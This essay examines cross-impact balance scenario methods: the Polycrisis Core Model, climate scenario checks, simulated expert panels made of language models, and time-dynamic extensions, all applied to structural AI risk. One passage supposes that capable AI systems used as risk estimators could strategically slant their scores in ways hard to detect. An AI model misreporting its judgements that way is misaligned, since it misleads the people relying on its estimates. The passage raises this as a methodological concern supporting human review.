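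Homer-Dixon argues that CIB corrects a bias in older world models. World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth* in 1972, used differential equations, which need measurable quantities, so such models tend to represent physical processes well and social ones poorly. CIB can use an expert's statement that one change will probably lead to another. That is an advantage, but scoring by confidence probably brings back a milder form of the same bias, because well-studied influences will tend to outweigh poorly studied ones.

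### The stable futures

Versions 2.5 and 3.0 each have 11 consistent scenarios, which the team calls attractors. In version 2.5, nine of them are similar enough for the team to group as "Illiberal Decline". The other two are a collapse called "Mad Max" and a very good future called "Hope". Homer-Dixon describes three of the scenarios in version 3.0 in detail:

| Descriptor | Illiberal blocs | Mad Max | Hope |
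|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Illiberal democracy | Nonocracy | Strong democracy |
| World order | Consolidated blocs | Fragmentation | Multilateral rules |
| Conflict | Civil or proxy war | Non-state violence | Low violence |
| Information technology | Unmanaged rollout | Limited rollout | Managed rollout |
| Economy | Low growth | Unmanaged failure | Guided growth |
| Inequality | High | High | Low |
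| Burden of disease | Medium | High | Low |
| Food | Present industrial system | Failed industrial system | Agri-tech breakthrough |
| Energy | Mostly fossil fuels | Mostly fossil fuels | Clean-tech breakthrough |
| Transport | Fit for now | Fragmented and failing | Fit for the future |
| Warming by 2100 | 2.5 to 4 °C | 2.5 to 4 °C | 2.5 to 4 °C |

The team also rates every state for wellbeing, from 0 to 4. The ratings total 41 out of a possible 44 for Hope, 17 for illiberal blocs and 7 for Mad Max. Even Hope has the same warming as the others.

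The 11 scenarios include many near-duplicates. All nine scenarios of Illiberal Decline in version 2.5 have a consistency margin of 0, so at least one descriptor in each has two or more states tied for the highest score. Scenarios 1 and 5 differ only in how far the climate warms, as do 2 and 3. Scenarios 6 and 8 differ only in whether the government is a strong autocracy or an illiberal democracy, and scenarios 7, 9 and 10 differ only in the type of violence. These differences reflect ties because a descriptor's scores depend only on the other descriptors, which are the same within each group. Counting each group once leaves six futures: four forms of decline, Mad Max and Hope.

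Raising the score of one tied state by a single point would remove the scenarios that contain the states it was tied with. Mad Max has a margin of 1 and Hope a margin of 2, so both are slightly more robust. Still, one-point changes to three scores could remove Hope if all three affected the same descriptor.

Homer-Dixon measures stability differently, by the *total impact score*, which adds up the support for all the chosen states. By this measure, Mad Max is the most stable scenario in version 2.5, at 116, followed by Hope at 81, while the other nine score between 53 and 63. But a scenario can have a high total even if one of its descriptors is weak. Hope has a larger margin than Mad Max, so which of the two is more stable depends on the measure.

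Ten of the 45 states, including warming below 2.5 °C, thick global governance and great-power war, do not occur in any of the 11 scenarios of version 2.5. A planner who prepared only for the stable futures would therefore not prepare for a great-power war, even though one could end within a few years and still do more damage than decades of illiberal decline.

### How many configurations lead to Hope?

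The team uses succession to find out where the inconsistent configurations lead. Its figures for the two extreme futures have changed considerably within a year:

| Date of results | Lead to Hope | Lead to collapse |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 11,118 | 539,844 |
| November 2025 | About 100,000 | About 500,000 |
| April 2026 | 51,733 | 688,451 |
| August 2026 | About 67,000 | About 677,000 |

The November figures come from *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025), an account of a webinar that Homer-Dixon gave. In every row, more configurations lead to collapse than to Hope, but the ratio varies between about 5 to 1 and nearly 50 to 1.

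Part of the explanation is the succession rule, which Homer-Dixon said in the webinar affects the outcomes. Version 2.5 moved all the inconsistent descriptors at once. Version 3.0 moves only the most inconsistent one, and only by a step the team considers possible. For instance, an economy can drop from guided growth to unmanaged failure in one step but needs two to return. The team must also have changed some of the scores, because Hope has the same states in both versions but its total impact score rose from 81 to 85, and the succession rule cannot affect that total. The published figures don't separate the effect of the new rule from that of the new scores.

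The team says that every inconsistent configuration moves to one of the consistent scenarios. But in version 2.5, the weights of the 11 scenarios add up to only 3,590,253, and the remaining 460,000 or so configurations presumably end in cycles. That is about 40 times as many configurations as lead to Hope, so a world that swings between order and breakdown seems worth describing.

CIB weights are not probabilities, although Homer-Dixon and colleagues call the stable futures the world's "most probable" ones. The size of a basin (the set of configurations that lead to one scenario) depends on how finely the team divided its descriptors. Four of the conflict descriptor's five states are violent, so 80 per cent of all configurations are violent before the scores have any effect. With one violent state and one peaceful one, the share would be 50 per cent, and the basins might have quite different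 sizes even if everyone's beliefs about war stayed the same.

The team now uses the basins to look for policies. According to its August results, the present world would drift into a "Deterioration" scenario if nobody intervened. In version 3.0, one of the configurations that lead to Hope is only two social and two material steps from the present. But the count treats all steps as equal, and rebuilding a democracy may be much harder than improving transport.

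It is hard to say how much of this another team's scores would reproduce. Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect their errors to be mostly unbiased and so to cancel out, but errors shared within a group may not. If all its members slightly overrate the benefits of democracy, the mistake will recur wherever democracy influences something else. The team acknowledges that its members' values affect their judgement and that it cannot represent every worldview. It has also promised to publish a justification for each score, which Homer-Dixon described in April 2026 as still to come. One partial check is a matrix that the team had Anthropic's Claude fill in, which produced six stable futures, five bad and one nearly identical to Hope.

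### Democracy and technology in the model

Homer-Dixon said in the webinar that there seemed to be no route to Hope without democracy. This claim fits the version 2.5 scenarios, in which strong democracy occurs only in Hope. But eight of Hope's other ten states, including low violence, guided growth and low inequality, also occur only there, so the list of scenarios is no reason to single out democracy. The claim must rest on the succession paths. A more direct test would be to set all of democracy's influences to zero, check whether Hope remained consistent, and repeat this for each of the other descriptors. The team was still working on its sensitivity analysis at the time of the webinar.

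Hope shares two states with other futures. One is managed rollout of information technology, which also occurs in two scenarios with international war, one of them under a strong autocracy. In this model, managing technology well is therefore not enough for a good outcome, and an autocracy can do it too. Homer-Dixon includes a "High-tech Autocracy" among the main futures in the August 2026 results, which have ten attractors instead of 11.

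AI is not a descriptor in any of these versions. The three states of information technology describe how widely it spreads and under what control. They don't specify what the technology can do, who owns it or whether it replaces workers, and no descriptor covers where government revenue comes from. The descriptors therefore can't represent the chain that Kulveit and colleagues describe, from lost wages to weaker democracy. A country where AI did nearly all the work could count as Hope as long as growth was guided, the rollout was managed and democracy was still strong in 2040. Kulveit and colleagues would consider that country at risk, because its government would no longer depend on its citizens.

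### Testing the climate panel's storylines

The Polycrisis Core Model cannot show whether CIB finds futures that storytellers miss, because there is no matching set of stories to compare it with. Climate research offers a better test. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, published a set of emissions scenarios built around four main storylines. Researchers used them widely but also criticised them, partly because nobody had a systematic way to check that the assumptions in each storyline fitted together.

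Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) ran such a check in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*. They used CIB to construct a very large number of combinations of the scenarios' assumptions and rank them by consistency. The ranking showed that the panel's four storylines varied widely in consistency and that the published set underrepresented futures in which development relies heavily on carbon. Vanessa Schweizer later joined the Polycrisis Core Model team.

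This is probably the best evidence that enumeration can find futures that expert storytellers overlook. The panel's scenarios were a major international effort, and the missing futures mattered because a set with few carbon-heavy futures gives policymakers little sense of how high emissions might go. In *Telling better stories*, a commentary on the study, Kemp-Benedict (2012) concluded that CIB should be useful for building the next round of climate scenarios.

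A storyline's consistency depends on the scores in the matrix, so a low rank shows that the storyline conflicts with those scores, but the storyline could still be right. The study was useful whether or not it predicted emissions correctly, because it identified a kind of future that the panel had neglected, and experts could then discuss whether the neglect was justified.

### Building the next climate scenarios

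For the next round, climate researchers planned five types of future, called Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which differ in how hard it is to cut emissions and to adapt to a warmer climate. Both tasks are easy in one type, moderately hard in another and hard in a third. In the remaining two, one task is much harder than the other.

This time, researchers used CIB while the pathways were still being developed. A survey of 25 experts produced 13 descriptors, including population, income, education, quality of governance and capacity for innovation. Each had a low, medium and high state, which gives 3¹³ = 1,594,323 configurations. Nineteen experts provided the 1,404 scores, with each expert scoring only the part of the matrix they knew about. The researchers examined the 1,000 most consistent configurations. Some were not fully consistent, but their inconsistency was at most 9 points, compared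 with 93 or more for the worst configurations.

All five types occurred among the 1,000, though the mixed types were less common. In 850, the two tasks were easy, moderate or hard together. The researchers had enough experts to form two panels, so they could also see which findings depended on whom they asked. Both panels' scores linked poor governance, through its effects on poverty and education, with difficulty in adapting. The first panel's scores also allowed a more surprising future, in which a highly innovative world cuts emissions but does little to raise incomes or improve schools. The second panel's scores led to a different conclusion about innovation.

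Models of energy and the economy often leave out governance because it is hard to quantify, but CIB made its indirect effects visible. This suggests that AI scenarios can also miss important effects when they leave out such descriptors, as the Centre for Future Generations did with public backlash and job losses. The climate results cannot show that this happened in the AI study.

This exercise was a weaker search for neglected futures than the test of the earlier storylines, because the researchers had defined the five types in advance and every configuration had to fall into one of them. CIB could have shown that a type was empty, but it could not have revealed a sixth. The results also depended on how the researchers measured difficulty. Giving some descriptors more weight than others could increase the number of mixed futures.

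### CIB studies about AI

Researchers have applied CIB to AI mainly on questions narrower than the future of a whole society. In a doctoral thesis at Durban University of Technology in South Africa, *A methodology for consistent scenario construction through novel crowdsourcing*, Thompson (2026) develops a procedure and applies it to renewable energy and to the adoption of AI in higher education. The procedure takes factors from existing studies, picks out the critical ones with a separate impact analysis, and fills in a CIB matrix with crowdsourced judgements. For AI in higher education, Thompson generates one set of fully consistent scenarios and another set with a different consistency threshold.

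A study of AI adoption in universities can treat the wider economy and politics as background. Structural risk arises from changes in that background, so a list of the conditions under which universities adopt AI would cover only a small part of it. It is unclear whether anyone has published a CIB model of structural AI risk as a whole. Thompson's thesis covers AI in one sector, and the Polycrisis Core Model covers all of society but has no descriptor for AI.

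Extending the Polycrisis Core Model may be easier than building a new model, and the Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* project page says that the team wants other groups to modify it. A group could, for example, add one descriptor for human work, with the states "mostly needed", "partly replaced" and "mostly replaced". It would need 3 × 45 = 135 scores for how work influences the existing states and another 135 for how they influence work. The number of configurations would triple to 12.15 million.

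However, the group would have to check the 1,832 existing scores before reusing them. CIB scores should cover only direct influences, and the existing score for information technology's influence on inequality, for example, may already include the effect of job losses. If work became a separate descriptor, the sums could count that effect twice, once through the old score and once through the new ones. The group would have to read the written justifications to see what each old score was meant to include, which it can do only once the team has published them.

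## Who supplies the judgements, and can language models do it?

Adding a descriptor for human work to the Polycrisis Core Model would take 270 new scores, on top of the 1,832 that the team has already entered. If a box has S states in total, and descriptor i has vᵢ of them, then

directed scores = S² − (v₁² + v₂² + … + v_N²).

S² counts every state paired with every state, and the subtraction removes the pairs within a single descriptor. Fifteen descriptors with three states each have 45 states and need 45² − 15 × 3² = 1,890 scores. Halving the formula's result gives the number of pairs to judge in morphological analysis, which is 981 for the Kilian study's box.

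At a minute per score, 1,890 scores take 31.5 hours. A group can first go through the 210 ordered pairs of descriptors and skip those where the first has no direct influence on the second, usually about half. That still leaves about 16 hours of scoring, which the whole panel has to attend.

### Asking people

Most groups collect their scores in workshops or interviews, and some take them partly from published research, as the Cascade Institute did. A workshop lets people explain their reasons, but *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, by Andrew Ross and Alan Ross, lists several weaknesses. Organisers choose a small number of participants, the majority or a dominant person can decide the outcome, and groups rarely record dissent. Thompson adds that people tire over repeated rounds and that seeking consensus tends to produce diluted, middle-ground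 judgements.

Thompson therefore recruited participants through posts on the social network X. They answered screening questions about their expertise, then scored influences from −2 to +2, separately and anonymously. The journal article *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios* (Thompson, Olugbara and Singh, 2026) presents the approach. Crowdsourcing in this way removes group pressure and can reach people in many countries. But the participants select themselves, and nobody has to defend a score to a colleague who disagrees.

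To shorten the survey, Thompson gave each factor two states, "high" and "low", and asked only about the effects of the high states. He then gave the low states the same scores with the signs reversed. This halves the work, but it makes every influence symmetrical, so the consistent scenarios again come in mirror-image pairs. In the invented box, the rentier state without mass unemployment would no longer have been consistent, because it depended on a one-sided influence of work on revenue.

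### Combining people who disagree

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to average the scores, but opposite views then cancel out. According to the annex to the 2026 British scenarios, highly capable AI could either set off an arms race or push countries to cooperate. If one expert scores its influence on cooperation at −3 and another at +3, the average is 0, which is also the score for no influence. Both experts think AI's capability is decisive, but in the averaged matrix much weaker influences would determine whether countries cooperate.

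Averaging the experts' matrices can also produce a scenario that nobody on the panel accepts. Suppose two experts assess a future in which people have jobs, the state gets its revenue from AI capital and the government is responsive. One thinks the state would drift back to wage taxes, which gives revenue a margin of −1, but that the government would stay responsive, which gives responsiveness a margin of +3. The other expects the reverse, with margins of +3 for revenue and −1 for responsiveness. Each expert's matrix rejects this future. Both averaged margins are +1, so the combined matrix accepts it if every other descriptor is stable.

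Averages do at least keep any scenario that is consistent in every expert's matrix. Medians may not. Thompson took the median of each cell, which is a sensible choice for scores that only rank influences, but here is what it can do to three experts who score what promotes an unresponsive government (with the opposite scores for a responsive one):

| Influence on low responsiveness | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Median |
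|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI capital | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| AI-made culture | −1 | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Intense competition | −1 | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 |

All three expect an unresponsive government, each for a different reason. The median matrix pushes firmly towards a responsive one.

A group can avoid these problems by keeping a separate matrix for each expert or camp and comparing the resulting lists. The climate researchers did this with their two panels. But each camp then has to fill in a whole matrix, including the parts it knows little about.

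Another option is an ensemble of many versions of a model with different assumptions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of an expert workshop, describes growing agreement that the field will need several models instead of one. Analysts can be more confident in a result when models with different assumptions agree on it, and disagreements show them which assumptions matter. Two models may rank the same policy first even if their estimates of harm differ widely. In CIB, a group could draw a thousand matrices from the range of its members' scores and report how often each scenario remains consistent. That share would measure agreement within the panel, not the scenario's probability. Weather forecasters can also weight each model by its past accuracy, but models of society in 2040 have no track record to use for this.

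### Adding up ranks

Even when a panel agrees on every score, critics can object that CIB adds up ranks as if they were measured quantities. Ross and colleagues accept this, but reply that multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the consistent scenarios unchanged, as Weimer-Jehle proved. The choice of unit therefore doesn't matter, but stretching some steps of the scale more than others can still change which scenarios are consistent. Ross and colleagues consider a controlled test of uneven stretching "ill-defined" for that reason. A group could still replace the scores 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 2 and 4, or with 2, 3 and 4, and report which scenarios remain consistent in every version.

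Some results hold for any spacing between the ranks. If each influence against a state can be paired with a different influence in its favour that is at least as strong, the state cannot lose, whatever numbers the ranks stand for. A strong and a weak influence in favour therefore outweigh one moderate influence against. But a strong and a weak influence on one side and two moderate ones on the other tie at 4 to 4 on the usual scale, and a small change in spacing could tip the result either way.

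Analysts more often test a matrix by adding random noise to the scores and counting how often each scenario survives. This is a good check on isolated mistakes but a weaker one on spacing, because an error in spacing shifts all the strong scores together, while independent errors partly cancel. A scenario can therefore survive thousands of noisy runs and still depend on how the panel understood the word "strong". Suppose 14 influences act on one state and each score is off by about 0.3. The total is typically off by about 1.1 (0.3 × √14) if the errors are independent, but by about 4.2 if they all point the same way.

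### One language model as the whole panel

Ross and Ross replaced the human panel with a single large language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, in a CIB study of Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The model played five experts, one each for policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. Ross and Ross told it to make the experts argue and not converge too quickly. For each item, every expert had to state a position with reasons, and the panel then had to agree on one answer and explain it.

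The simulated panel first settled the scope and chose 15 descriptors, such as policy stringency, the role of hydrogen and the deployment of renewables. It gave each three ordered states, then worked through the influences in batches small enough for the model to process at once. Finally, it chose the starting state of each descriptor and ruled out some combinations. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, a record few human workshops leave, so anyone who doubts a score can look up the argument behind it.

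For every cell, the panel agreed on a score and on its confidence in that score, from 1 to 5. To represent uncertainty, the program then drew the actual score at random around the agreed one, within limits of −3 and +3. The standard deviation was 0.2 for the most confident judgements and 1.5 for the least confident, and it grew by half between 2025 and 2050. By 2050 the least confident scores therefore had a standard deviation of 2.25 before the limits applied, so they carried little information on a scale of seven whole numbers. The program also added random shocks, some to the matrix and some to the impact scores. The box had more than 14 million configurations, so Ross and Ross sampled 10,000 runs instead of listing every consistent scenario.

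More of the runs moved towards net-zero emissions as 2050 approached. A second simulated panel, with ten stakeholders such as industry, trade unions and households, then picked one pathway to turn into numbers for energy models. It chose one that reaches net zero with little hydrogen and a late tightening of policy. This choice of a net-zero pathway is weak evidence about Germany, because Ross and Ross had instructed the panel to prefer such pathways unless it could justify an exception. Some of the scoring made finer distinctions, such as the panel's judgement that poor results on emissions would tighten policy more than good results would relax it. Thompson's shortcut removes this kind of one-sided influence.

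Ross and Ross did not have a human panel score the same descriptors or human experts rate the simulated scores. Their study therefore shows that a language model can complete the whole procedure and give readable reasons, in days instead of months by their account. It does not show whether the scores are any good. Ross and colleagues have since used a 15-descriptor energy matrix from Ross and Ross to demonstrate their own extension of CIB, so further research is already using simulated judgements.

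### How simulated experts compare with people

Nobody seems to have published a cell-by-cell comparison of a language model's CIB scores with a human panel's. The nearest thing to one is the matrix that the Polycrisis team had Claude fill in. Its one good future was nearly identical to the team's own, but two matrices can share a scenario and still differ in hundreds of scores. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) deals with a related task, using language models to identify causal links for probabilistic causal models.

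Tests of numerical estimates go further, and many use the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasoning and then revise their answers. The main reason to automate this method is to save experts' time. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a model of one risk can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of skills.

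Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, built panels of five simulated experts on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. They first asked the panels to predict how well AI agents had scored on three cybersecurity benchmarks, and the predictions correlated with the real results at 0.91 to 0.98. They then repeated a study in which two human panels had estimated the chance that an attacker with AI assistance could develop working malware. The human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5.0 points of one of them, and Claude's within 12.8. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, likewise found that simulated probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, and never more than 15 per cent away.

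These are good results, but the questions came with a briefing and often a known baseline. Agreement was worse further from the baseline. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, the simulated panels expected about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, while the human experts' median was 120 millimetres. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. A CIB study of AI and society has no baseline for most of its scores and looks decades ahead, so it resembles the questions on which the simulated panels did worst. Small differences also matter more in CIB, since changing one score by one point altered the list of futures in the box's invented example.

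The simulated experts were also too similar. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated one of the human studies, different personas on the same model began 2.4 points apart on average, and the gap shrank to 0.5 after they had read the summary. The same persona on two different models began 4.8 points apart and was still 4.4 apart afterwards. Most of the variety therefore came from the choice of model, and Ross and Ross used only one. Barrett and colleagues also found less spread among simulated experts than among human ones. Ganum and Atashbar (2026) report in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* that GPT models gave higher and less varied ratings than human experts did.

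Simulated experts can all make the same mistake, as one question in the Lorenz and Fritz study shows. The briefing for a question about ransomware gave the share of victims who pay, 30 per cent, and the amount they pay if they do, $550,000. The question was about the amount, but on each panel four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, even though they had been assigned different careers, from malware analyst to compliance officer. Both models made this mistake, so even a panel that mixed them would have been wrong.

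The arithmetic of averaging explains why larger panels don't help much. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n experts has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n].

Five independent experts reduce the variance to 0.20σ². With a correlation of 0.9, chosen for illustration, five experts reduce it only to 0.92σ², and a thousand only to 0.90σ². Such a panel would look unanimous but be nearly as wrong as one member. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the final spread within a panel understates the uncertainty, and recommend looking at the first round and at the disagreement between different models. This is a problem for Ross and Ross's confidence codes, which come from a single model after its simulated experts have reached consensus.

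### Language models on the future of AI

For a study of structural AI risk, the strongest reason to use language models is that they can repeat the scoring many times with little human work. Five different models could each fill in a matrix of 1,890 scores 20 times, giving 189,000 scores. At a minute each, these would take people 3,150 hours. A group could reword the descriptors, split a state in two or remove an assumption, and then check whether the matrix still produces the same futures. It could also update the matrix when the facts change, which for AI may be every few months. When Lorenz and Fritz updated the ice-sheet briefing with observations from after 2018, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11 to 28 per cent. A clearer question and another run were also enough to fix the ransomware mistake.

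The main reason for caution is that language models learned about the future of AI from what people have written about it, and much of that is about races, takeovers and sudden breakthroughs. A model may give a high score to the influence of an arms race on unsafe AI because that story is common in its training data, and a low score to the influence of government revenue on political responsiveness because few people have written about it. CIB would then return the familiar stories as consistent scenarios, which would look like independent confirmation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* cites a test in which language models' estimates were biased towards well-represented contexts.

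An early experiment fits this worry. In *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) had GPT-4o mini play both the organiser and all the experts in a Delphi study of generative AI. Across 12 runs with 5 or 15 simulated experts, geopolitics and collaboration came up every time, economic disparities in 11 runs, culture in 4, and psychology and society in 2. The 14 topics they list include neither human work nor the source of government revenue, so a morphological box built from those topics would miss the chain that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Bertolotti and Mari could not tell whether the recurring themes came from the model or from their opening questions. The model was also small, and its knowledge was more than a year out of date. A current model with a good briefing would probably do better, but someone would have to choose what goes into the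 briefing.

Human experts also read the same stories, and the British and CFG scenario teams even shared advisers. The difference is one of degree, and analysts can reduce it. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that giving a language model a role makes its opinions considerably more diverse, and that adding personas widens the range more than describing each one in greater detail. But diverse opinions can still share an error, as the ransomware question showed. Using models from several developers should help more.

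*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* raises another concern, "epistemic circularity", in which the systems that estimate the risk are the same kind as those that pose it. As AI systems become more capable and more aware of how people use their answers, they may slant those answers strategically. A score of −1 instead of −2 for the effect of AI revenue on democracy would be hard to notice among 1,890 others. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even where a simulated one is equally accurate.

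Both concerns favour dividing the work between language models and human experts. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) proposes such a division for health care, in which AI helps a small panel of senior experts combine their reasoning and the experts interpret the result. In CIB, language models could fill in the whole matrix several times, and the analysts could then find the few scores that change the list of futures. In the invented box, those were the effects of competition and politics on work. Human experts would have time to discuss two influences properly. They should score them before seeing the models' scores, since people who see a number first tend to stay close to it.

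## Can the methods describe slow change as well as end states?

Neither a cross-impact matrix nor a morphological box contains dates. A group could write dates into the states, such as "mostly replaceable by 2035", but each configuration would still describe one moment. CIB then keeps only the configurations that would last. But the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is a transition between lasting arrangements, and it could take decades.

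In the invented box, the path from a responsive government to an unresponsive one went through three inconsistent configurations, including the first. If each lasted ten years, people would live for thirty years in societies that a list of consistent scenarios leaves out. A government could probably change course most easily during those years.

### Reading succession as history

Succession does pass through the missing configurations, but Weimer-Jehle presents it as a way to search for consistent scenarios without testing every configuration, not as a history of how a system changes. All its update rules find the same consistent scenarios, whatever route they take, because under each rule nothing changes once every descriptor is in its most favoured state. In *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues (2023) warn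 against expecting the route to match the behaviour of a real system.

The route can vary a lot even in the invented box. When all the inconsistent descriptors move at once, AI takes over the culture before the government stops responding. The adiabatic rule moves one descriptor at a time from an ordered list. If the list follows the order of the box, the government stops responding while people still make most of the culture. Both paths end in the same scenario, but cultural change gives early warning of political change only on the first.

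An analyst who reads either path as history assumes that every step takes about the same time, that the influences keep their strength throughout, and that only the present configuration matters, however long it has lasted. This reading also requires the states to be reversible. Schweizer and colleagues give the example of a technological breakthrough, which a later succession step might undo. The invented box has the same flaw. If an agreement restrains competition, succession moves work from "mostly replaceable" back to "needed", even though engineers would still know how to build the machines. The group would have to rename the state "mostly replaced", which a government could reverse.

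Attractor weights depend on the route as well. Schweizer and colleagues compared the rules on a small matrix of population, income per head and education, each with a low, medium and high state. The 27 configurations divide up as follows:

| Where succession ends | All descriptors at once | Adiabatic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low population, high income, high education | 15 | 17 |
| High population, medium income, medium education | 3 | 4 |
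| High population, low income, low education | 1 | 6 |
| A cycle between two configurations | 8 | 0 |

Demographers call the third outcome a demographic trap. When all descriptors change at once, the only configuration that leads to the trap is the trap itself. Under the adiabatic rule, which changes one descriptor at a time, six configurations lead to it. The cycle cannot occur under this rule, because it requires income and education to swap places in a single step. The paths therefore depend on the rule chosen, and this caution also applies to the Polycrisis Core Model, whose team looks for policies along such paths.

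### Steps that happen by chance

Schweizer and colleagues replace the fixed rule with probabilities. At each step, one descriptor may change to any of its other states, or nothing may change. The probability of a particular change is

f(βΔ) / [f(0) + Σ f(βΔ′)].

Here Δ is the new state's score minus the present state's score, and the sum runs over every possible single change. The function f rises with Δ, so changes that lead to higher scores are more likely. The number β sets how closely the system follows the scores. The probability that nothing changes has f(0) as its numerator.

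In the configuration with intense competition and everything else in its first state, changing work would gain 2 points, changing competition 0, changing culture −2, and changing revenue or politics −6. With β = 1 and f(x) = eˣ, work changes with a probability of 7.39 / 9.53, or 78 per cent. With f(x) = π/2 + arctan x, which Schweizer and colleagues also try, the probability is 40 per cent. Competition has a 10 per cent chance of easing with the first function and 24 per cent with the second, although nothing in the box pushes it either way. A group that regards competition as a policy choice would have to hold it fixed.

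The choice of function matters even more for the demographic trap. With the same expert scores, a country in the trap has a 0.98 probability of staying there for another step under a logistic function, f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and about 0.17 under the arctan function. If the probability of staying is p, the average stay is 1/(1 − p) steps, which is about 50 steps under the logistic function and 1.2 under the arctan function. Schweizer and colleagues call the results a thought experiment and advise against quoting the probabilities as forecasts.

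The comparison with published population research is more persuasive. In the model, schooling can pull a country out of the trap, and in the arctan version this is more likely to work if incomes grow at the same time. Both findings fit what demographers have observed. Such a check requires a record of many countries that have already made the transition, and nobody has one for AI.

This extension needs no new scores, only f and β. But Schweizer and colleagues interpret β as confidence in the experts' judgements, which confuses uncertainty about the scores with uncertainty in how the society behaves. If the panel became less sure of its scores, it would lower β, and the modelled society would become more changeable even though nothing about the society had changed.

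### Influences that change along the way

Energy scenarios often extend trends in a straight line, although the main variables have changed abruptly in the past. *How to deal with non-linear pathways towards energy futures* (Vögele, Poganietz and Mayer, 2019) uses a small CIB model to show how the method could represent such breaks. In this approach, called dynamic CIB, some descriptors have a threshold and others follow a cycle, in which the state in each period depends on the previous one. Analysts first find the consistent scenarios for the first period. If a scenario reaches a threshold, experts write a new matrix for the next period. This produces a tree of scenarios with one path from the start to each endpoint.

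A threshold can represent lock-in. In the invented box, suppose that a government that has stopped responding to citizens begins to protect the automation that funds it. The group could add a rule that raises the weight of politics on work from 1 to 3 in the period after one that ends with low responsiveness. An international agreement to restrain competition could still undo the other changes while the weight was 1, but not once it had risen to 3.

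A single matrix cannot produce this result, because its weight for politics is fixed at either 1 or 3 for all periods. The experts have to decide where the threshold lies and what scores apply beyond it. These may be the hardest judgements in the exercise, since nobody has observed a government past the threshold.

Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, objects that nobody can predict which scenarios will reach a threshold, so the panel may have to reconvene after every period. If each matrix yields two consistent scenarios and each scenario needs its own matrix for the next period, four periods could require 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 matrices.

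Zhao's alternative is to write one matrix for each time span at the outset, all with the same descriptors and states. The analyst calculates the consistent scenarios for each span, picks the one with the highest attractor weight, and joins the chosen scenarios into a chain. For a box of 15 descriptors with three states each, four spans still require 4 × 1,890 = 7,560 scores. Zhao describes the procedure without a test case.

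This approach can represent delays well. For example, work could have no influence on culture in the first span and a strong influence in the third. But the scenario for one span has no effect on the next, so a country could be a rentier state in the 2030s and a flourishing democracy in the 2040s without any explanation. Zhao recognises that a symmetrical matrix, like the original one for the invented box, gives very good and very bad scenarios equal weight, so they may alternate along the chain. Zhao suggests that analysts add weights or that experts vote on the scenarios. Either would give a smoother story, but only because of the choices those people made. Zhao also describes the chain as the most probable path, but attractor weights cannot establish that.

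### Periods that end out of balance

Both approaches still require each period to end in a consistent scenario. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, drops that requirement. Succession runs for a limited number of steps in each period, and the next period starts from wherever it stopped. Ross measures how far a path has been out of balance with a "burden",

B = Σ max(0, −μₜ),

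where μₜ is the consistency margin of the configuration at the end of period t. In the invented box, with one step per period, the four configurations on the path to an unresponsive government have margins of −2, −6, −6 and 0. The burden is 2 + 6 + 6 = 14.

The burden measures pressure to change, not harm. The last configuration on this path adds nothing to the burden, even though citizens have lost their influence in that configuration. The burden also has no natural unit, because doubling every score would raise it to 28 without changing which scenarios are consistent.

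Ross keeps the random shocks and randomly drawn scores from the earlier study that used a simulated panel, but lets an analyst switch each on separately. Ross also adds "regimes" with different matrices. A rule can switch between regimes depending on the path so far, which would allow thresholds.

The test used the simulated panel's 15-descriptor energy matrix, with six periods from 2025 to 2050 and 500 runs of each kind. In the runs with one unusually strong shock, in 2030, 43 per cent of periods ended out of balance and the average burden was 16.5, or a shortfall of about 6.4 points for each unbalanced period. In the runs with uncertain scores, 2.8 per cent ended with high emissions, which happened rarely or never in the other kinds of run.

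Both results depend heavily on settings that Ross chose. Succession could take at most seven steps per period, each moving one descriptor, so a system of 15 descriptors often had no time to settle. Ross set this limit because most periods would otherwise have ended in the same net-zero scenario. The 43 per cent therefore partly reflects an assumption that at most seven changes fit into five years. The spread of the uncertain scores also grew sixfold by 2050, so a standard deviation of 1.5 in 2025 would become 9, on a scale that runs from −3 to +3. If the experts' figure was 0, about three quarters of the draws would then land on one of the two limits. Some of the high-emissions endings may therefore reflect nearly random matrices more than the energy system.

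Ross calls dynamic CIB "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and rejects its use as a quantitative analysis of how real systems adjust. The paper also includes no full sensitivity analysis. For structural risk, the method is probably most useful for separating causes. A group could check whether citizens lose influence only after a shock, only under certain scores, or in nearly every run.

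### Indirect influence and resistance to change

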